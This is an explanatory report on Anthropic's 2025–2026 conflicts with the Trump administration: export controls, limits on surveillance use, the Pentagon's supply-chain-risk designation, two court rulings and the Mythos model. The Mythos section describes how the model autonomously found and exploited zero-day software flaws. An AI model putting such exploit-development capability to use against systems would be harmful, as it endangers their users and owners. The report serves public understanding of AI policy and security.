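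Here the hiring and the policy dispute are hard to separate. A Trump official could easily conclude that a Biden appointee was defending his old rule in a new job. But Clark, who had never worked for Biden, had similar worries. At a Semafor event that month, he compared data centres to factories that could make both cars and tanks, and said security would need very close scrutiny in countries without long-standing ties to the United States. He also saw the appeal of a worldwide AI industry running on American chips.

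The bigger argument was over chip sales to China. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, as Anthropic had wanted, then let them resume that summer. Amodei kept up the pressure in the autumn. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025), he met Trump officials and senators from both parties on December 4, two days after Chhabra's Senate testimony, with export controls on the agenda.

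On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Anthropic got its meetings that same week, but the decision went against what it had argued for. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

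Officials who favoured the sales thought that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it, and would otherwise buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The disagreement is largely about how fast China can make good chips in quantity. If it can do so soon, Nvidia loses a market under a ban and America gains little time. Otherwise, each H200 sold gives Chinese labs computing power they would not have had. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting the sales, because those labs compete with it, though it had given up revenue by ending sales of its own services to companies under Chinese control.

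### Limits on police use of Claude

Anthropic does not let customers use its Claude models for domestic surveillance. In September 2025, two senior officials complained anonymously to Semafor that Anthropic had refused when federal law enforcement contractors asked for exceptions. The rule affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025).

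The contractors couldn't always switch to another supplier because, the officials said, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. Contractors could get it through Amazon's cloud service for government. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons. One of them said the company was making a moral judgement about how the police do their jobs.

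The charge of selective enforcement is weak. The restriction had long been in force, and neither official gave an example of a use that Anthropic had allowed under Biden and refused under Trump. Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance, so an agency could pay for the model and only then discover which uses were prohibited. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority was allowed.

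Albergotti pointed out that traditional software doesn't work this way. An agency can use Excel to track weapons or pencils, and Microsoft has no say. This is a fair description of what government buyers expect, but a less convincing argument that AI companies should accept the same terms, because a spreadsheet can't read a million private messages and pick out the ones of interest. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a much more serious dispute over this issue in 2026.

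### October 2025: Sacks against Anthropic

On October 13 Clark published an essay about his fears about AI, writing, "What we are dealing with is a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

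Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Bloomberg then suggested that the government was singling Anthropic out, Sacks denied it and, in a post quoted by CryptoRank, pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. In his view, Anthropic itself had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

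Sacks had a serious argument. Critics of Biden's order had already warned that regulation favours large companies, and frightening the public about AI creates demand for more regulation. Anthropic also spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first, according to Politico figures cited by Gizmodo.

But SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. It applies to Anthropic and to competitors that are mostly larger, and exempts the start-ups that Sacks said he was protecting. A start-up would have to comply once its revenue passed $500 million, but by then it could afford to. One company is also unlikely to have been principally responsible for hundreds of state bills when most Republican governors were defending states' right to pass them. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed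 tech interests themselves, which made the accusation of capture odd.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably did little to help Anthropic with Republicans.

### Amodei's reply

On October 21, Anthropic published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which addressed the criticisms without mentioning Sacks by name.

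| Criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic opposes the administration | It had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and ran on classified networks. It had praised the Action Plan, and he had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. |
| It hires Democrats | Every major AI company hires from both parties. Anthropic chooses people for expertise, integrity and competence, and its advisory council includes senior officials from Trump's first term. |
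| It fought the moratorium on state laws | This was one provision of a large bill, and it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic would prefer a single national standard and had proposed one. |
| It wants rules that hurt start-ups | SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Tens of thousands of start-ups are its customers. |
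| State laws help China win | Selling American chips to China is a much bigger danger than one state law that covers only the largest companies. |
| Claude has a left-wing bias | A study by the conservative Manhattan Institute found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors. In a Stanford study, users rated many other companies' models as more biased. |

Amodei's answer on start-ups is good because anyone can check the exemption in the law. His answer on bias is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The Manhattan Institute had tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was out of date by October, and for the newer models Amodei relied on Anthropic's own reports. He also conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply.

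The claim of broad agreement is true but leaves out a good deal. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president. Axios described him as "noticeably absent" from White House technology events, and Quartz mentioned a dinner that Trump hosted in September. Of the three events in Amodei's statement, he attended the one in Pennsylvania, and colleagues went to the two at the White House. He presented the moratorium as a "single" disagreement, but in the same statement he also attacked chip sales to China, an important issue for the administration.

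Amodei was right that other labs had also hired former Biden officials, and OpenAI had hired more of them than Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced its advisory council in August, about three months after Semafor reported the complaints at the White House. Three of the eleven members had served in Trump's first administration, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) summarised Amodei as saying that the company had hired senior Trump officials, but Amodei claimed only that they advised the company and that it employed Republicans.

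The posts by Sacks that the press quoted in October were about lobbying, fear and publicity, and did not mention the hires. He raised them in a March 2026 post about Biden's AI staff, which had nearly 60 million views by MRC Free Speech America's count. He was responding to an old video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused Biden's officials of trying to centralise AI. By the time this private grievance became a public accusation, the policy dispute had been under way for most of a year. The hires made it easier for the administration to attribute Anthropic's positions to loyalty to Biden and stop debating them on their merits.

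### OpenAI asks for help

OpenAI started the year in a much better position than Anthropic. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood with Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump could boast about a huge investment, and Altman became publicly associated with the president. OpenAI also agreed with the administration about state AI laws, so it avoided the administration's largest dispute with Anthropic.

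In its March proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" that the government could direct, and for access to government data. In October it wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, asking that Congress's tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centres. It also asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used for his reporting rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren set out these requests in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

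In early November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres. A government backstop is a promise to cover losses if the borrower can't pay, which lowers the interest lenders charge but leaves taxpayers with the risk. Friar soon said the word had "muddied the point". Altman wrote on X on November 6 that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. Sacks wrote the same day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed.

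OpenAI can argue that a tax credit open to every data-centre builder is ordinary industrial policy, and that the Action Plan itself called for much more infrastructure. But OpenAI's requests would have moved public money towards one of the industry's largest companies, which fits the usual meaning of capture at least as well as Anthropic's support for a disclosure law does. Sacks turned down the bailout without accusing OpenAI of anything comparable.

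Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized OpenAI in a November 18 letter to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. She wrote that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately borrowing so much, and becoming so entangled with the government and the rest of the economy, that Washington would have to step in. This was conjecture, and she accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees have proper uses. She asked whether any White House official had met with OpenAI or another AI company about a government backstop, and requested the dates and attendees of any such meetings by December 1.

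## 2026: the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the court cases

In 2025 Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance annoyed officials who wanted Claude for police work. In early 2026 a similar restriction in its terms for the Pentagon led to the worst break so far between a frontier lab and the executive branch. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued over both designations. A court in California struck one down in August, and a court in Washington upheld the other in September.

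### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

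Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave ordinary customers. Officers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the contract alone.

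In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude made too many mistakes for a job where one mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he also argued that Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. He told Michael that Anthropic was describing how its models behave, not second-guessing military operations. But the company also objected on principle, telling the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

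### The deadline and the designation

On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

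They met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

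Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. In it, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

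Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude in a customer-service chatbot, an example Lin gave in March (quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic that was unrelated to their defence work.

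The personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the orders. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

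Afterwards, on Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In the passages Lin quotes, Michael gave four reasons for his judgement: Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He did not mention Anthropic's former Biden officials, and neither did Trump or Hegseth in their posts. In a message to staff that leaked on March 4, Amodei gave a different explanation: the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its red lines.

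Sacks complained on X about Biden's AI staff that same month, so the hires may have added to the bad feeling. But the evidence that they caused the break is much weaker than the evidence that a quarrel over contract terms and publicity did. Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board, but the dispute continued.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It published some of the agreement's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

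| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in its usage policy, which excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols |
| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control | Only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as computers carried on a weapon |
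| Who monitors it | Software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs its own safety software |
| Control after delivery | None: Anthropic can't change or shut down the model | OpenAI can update its classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses |

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused and kept more technical control. It also said it had its own red lines and could independently check that the Pentagon did not cross them. It kept its models off edge devices to prevent their use in autonomous lethal weapons.

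The most important difference concerns lawful surveillance. Suppose an agency legally buys location records on millions of Americans and wants a model to work out who attends which church. Anthropic's contract would probably have forbidden this as mass surveillance. A clause allowing all lawful purposes permits it unless some law or protocol forbids it. OpenAI's classifiers might still block the request, but then the company would have something close to the veto Hegseth had said no supplier would hold. If the contract takes priority over the classifiers, OpenAI's red lines offer little protection beyond what the law already provides.

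OpenAI's approach, however, is better at catching violations. Anthropic would have had no way of knowing if an officer had broken its rules, whereas OpenAI can see at least some of what its safety software detects. In his leaked message, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it as "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his message is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work.

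Michael's memo is hard to reconcile with this deal. One of his main fears was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, which it had no means of doing. OpenAI has more power to do this because it provides a cloud service and safety software that it updates itself. Officials could reply that they trusted OpenAI and not Anthropic, but then their concern was the supplier's attitude rather than its technology.

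### The case for the Pentagon, and the case for Anthropic

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company with unelected directors should not use its terms of service to fill gaps in surveillance law, especially when its rules contain words as disputable as "mass". Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress writes and courts interpret. If those laws allow too much surveillance, the Pentagon argues, Congress should change them.

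Such rules can also cause trouble in the field. Michael testified that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as having to wait for a private company's permission in the middle of a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The legal site Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation but agreed that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerning questions about reliability.

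Anthropic's case starts from the ordinary freedom of a business to choose what it sells. An engineer who knows that a machine is unsafe for some job should be able to refuse to supply it for that job. The company knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and a lawful use can still be beyond what the model does reliably. Both restrictions had also been in force throughout the relationship, while the Pentagon vetted and praised the product. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentary by thezvi that is sympathetic to Anthropic, called the demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual and pointed out that the company was willing to let the contract end.

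These two positions are compatible up to a point, since either side can refuse a contract over the restrictions on Claude. The designation requires further justification because it also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon and marks Anthropic as a security threat. The best justification is that ending Anthropic's own contract would still leave Claude inside products that other companies sell to the armed forces. The government argued this in court, but Lin found that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already offered ways to deal with subcontractors.

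### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of Title 41. Both let officials exclude an information technology supplier without following the usual procedure for barring contractors. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power, in September 2025. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

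| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law of 2010 for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies in general |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
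| What the agency must find, in writing | That exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consult procurement officials, and explain to congressional committees which milder measures it considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

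This is why Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. A company has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 decision in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic brought all its other claims to Lin's court in San Francisco, including its challenges to Trump's order and to Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

### The California ruling

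On March 26, Lin blocked all the orders before her while the case went on, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin thought the officials' words proved the motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The timing also pointed to retaliation, because nobody in the government had recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

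The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that officials had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term. This is a good argument, since the refusal clearly mattered. Lin rejected it partly because the government also claimed that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, which she took to mean that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. That inference seems a little too quick, because the refusal itself could have made officials suspicious. Her better evidence is Michael's memo, in which he treated the publicity as a reason in its own right.

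Lin also found several faults in the section 3252 designation:

- Congress wrote the law to deal with hidden sabotage by hostile actors. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued about them.
- Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would do, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He sent congressional committees six identical letters without the explanation that the law requires.
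- Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office the task.
- Anthropic had no chance to correct mistakes beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

The choice of official mattered most in the third fault, because Michael was judging a company he was negotiating with. An intelligence official with no stake in the contract might have reached the same view, but would probably have asked Anthropic how its technology worked.

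Michael's memo contained a basic technical error. In a March 17 declaration, he said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's experts explained that a deployed model doesn't change and that the company can't access it. A week later Michael dropped the claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin accepted that AI models are opaque, but the same worry applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before deploying it.

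She also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with its fears. A day after the designation, Michael had written that a deal was close, and by April officials were discussing joint projects using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. At one hearing she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

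Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. Anthropic said it wanted to keep working productively with the government, and Axios expected an appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during "an active military conflict".

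Anthropic had supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, signed another. Thayer filed the only brief for the Pentagon. At the hearing on May 19, two of the judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

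Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He held that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of principles and admits building in restrictions to stop them from doing certain things. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work as needed.

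He rejected both constitutional claims. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that it had told the company promptly and given it a fair chance to object afterwards. Anthropic used that chance to ask the Pentagon to reconsider and received a decision by early June, but the exclusion stayed in place.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fit the statute's definition of a risk. That would be a strange reason to dissent, so the summary should probably read "did not".

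### How two courts reached opposite results

The most obvious explanation is that the courts applied different statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", and an American company with a top-secret clearance is hard to describe as one. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests arguably does this, even if it acts openly and with good intentions.

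This reading is too broad because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off". The law still requires officials to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. But if courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on those findings too, a supplier that officials have come to distrust has little protection.

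The courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin was reviewing Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, both announced in angry posts and far broader than any security concern could justify. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors may use for the Pentagon's work. This decision looks much more like a customer choosing its suppliers, and so less like a punishment.

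The judges also disagreed about the same events, so the statutes alone don't explain their different conclusions. Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. The refusals in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas treated the overseas operation as a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain. Lin found that the dispute began when one Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use. Lin's account of these events is more detailed and convincing, though the Pentagon could still worry about what Anthropic would say next time.

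On speech, Katsas separated Anthropic's refusal from its public campaign, while Lin thought the officials themselves had not separated the two. On due process, they disagreed about whether an explanation and a chance to object could wait until after the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive the full determination until March 19. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse the delay, since the government had no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt the models already in use, and the Pentagon itself decides when to deploy a new one.

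Party loyalty can't fully explain the judges' positions. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sided with Anthropic.

### The rehearing request and the wind-down

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

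Some legal commentators found this persuasive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules.

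The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case doesn't commit the court to changing the result.

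In a memo in early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems. Lin dates the memo to March 5 and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to March 6, so the period ended at the start of September. Lin's order in March blocked the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation stayed in force, so the Pentagon still had legal grounds to keep Claude out.

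Accounts differ on how far the removal went. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude off its systems. But the government's lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports Lin cited.

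## April 2026: Anthropic's Mythos model and the official removed after four days

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude, other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The White House chief of staff met Dario Amodei on April 17 to discuss it. Six days later, Collin Burns, who had just left Anthropic, was removed from his new job as director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests such models.

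### What Mythos could do

Hackers break into computers by finding a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's developers don't know about.

Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos produced 181 working exploits when given the same test. The next version of Firefox had already fixed those flaws, so the experiment tested skill without putting users in danger.

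To look for zero-days, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work without help. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attached. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

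One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

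Some of the flaws Mythos found were less dangerous. Automated tests had run one faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Mythos found another flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

Anthropic could publish few details because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. It hired security professionals to check 198 of the reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. By June, the companies using Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

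Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October, said on his podcast that this time the danger was "more on the real side", since models that write better code will also find more bugs. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up", but made a narrower claim than Anthropic did, saying that the model could exploit systems with weak security.

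### Why Anthropic kept it from the public

A model that is better at fixing software flaws is also better at exploiting them. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning, so a general release would have given amateurs the same ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine several small footholds into a complete attack.

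Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because developers would be able to find flaws before they shipped a program. Until then, the world would still run on old software full of flaws. Anthropic therefore announced Mythos on April 7 without releasing it to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, seven other partners and more than 40 further organisations access so they could repair important software first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

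This could only buy time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese open-weight models would follow a year to a year and a half after that. His first prediction came true by early May, when Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos.

One of the names on Anthropic's technical report is Ben Buchanan, presumably the former Biden adviser whose work for the company had annoyed the White House a year earlier. None of the officials Axios quoted that month on relations with Anthropic mentioned him.

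### The government's first response

Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos's abilities before the announcement, including staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government and private networks. The source for this is an anonymous company official quoted in *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use Mythos on their own systems. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were among the banks testing it.

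A week later Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed agencies to say that his office was setting up protections that might let them use Mythos too. He worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing.

This happened about five weeks after Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and both of the company's lawsuits were still under way. The government was recommending Anthropic's product to the country's largest banks while telling judges that the armed forces couldn't safely depend on the company.

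The two positions are not quite contradictory, because a bank that scans its own code loses little if the supplier later withdraws the tool, whereas an army might lose a great deal. Mythos even helped the Pentagon's argument in one respect, since Anthropic alone had decided who could use a tool with obvious military value. But it also made a general boycott of Anthropic much riskier for the government, because agencies that took part would be defending their networks without the best available tool, against attackers who would soon have something similar.

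### The April 17 meeting

Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, met Amodei at the White House on April 17, and Bessent joined them. A Trump adviser explained why in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day: "This is a big problem. Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." According to another anonymous source, both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate and discuss how other departments could use Mythos.

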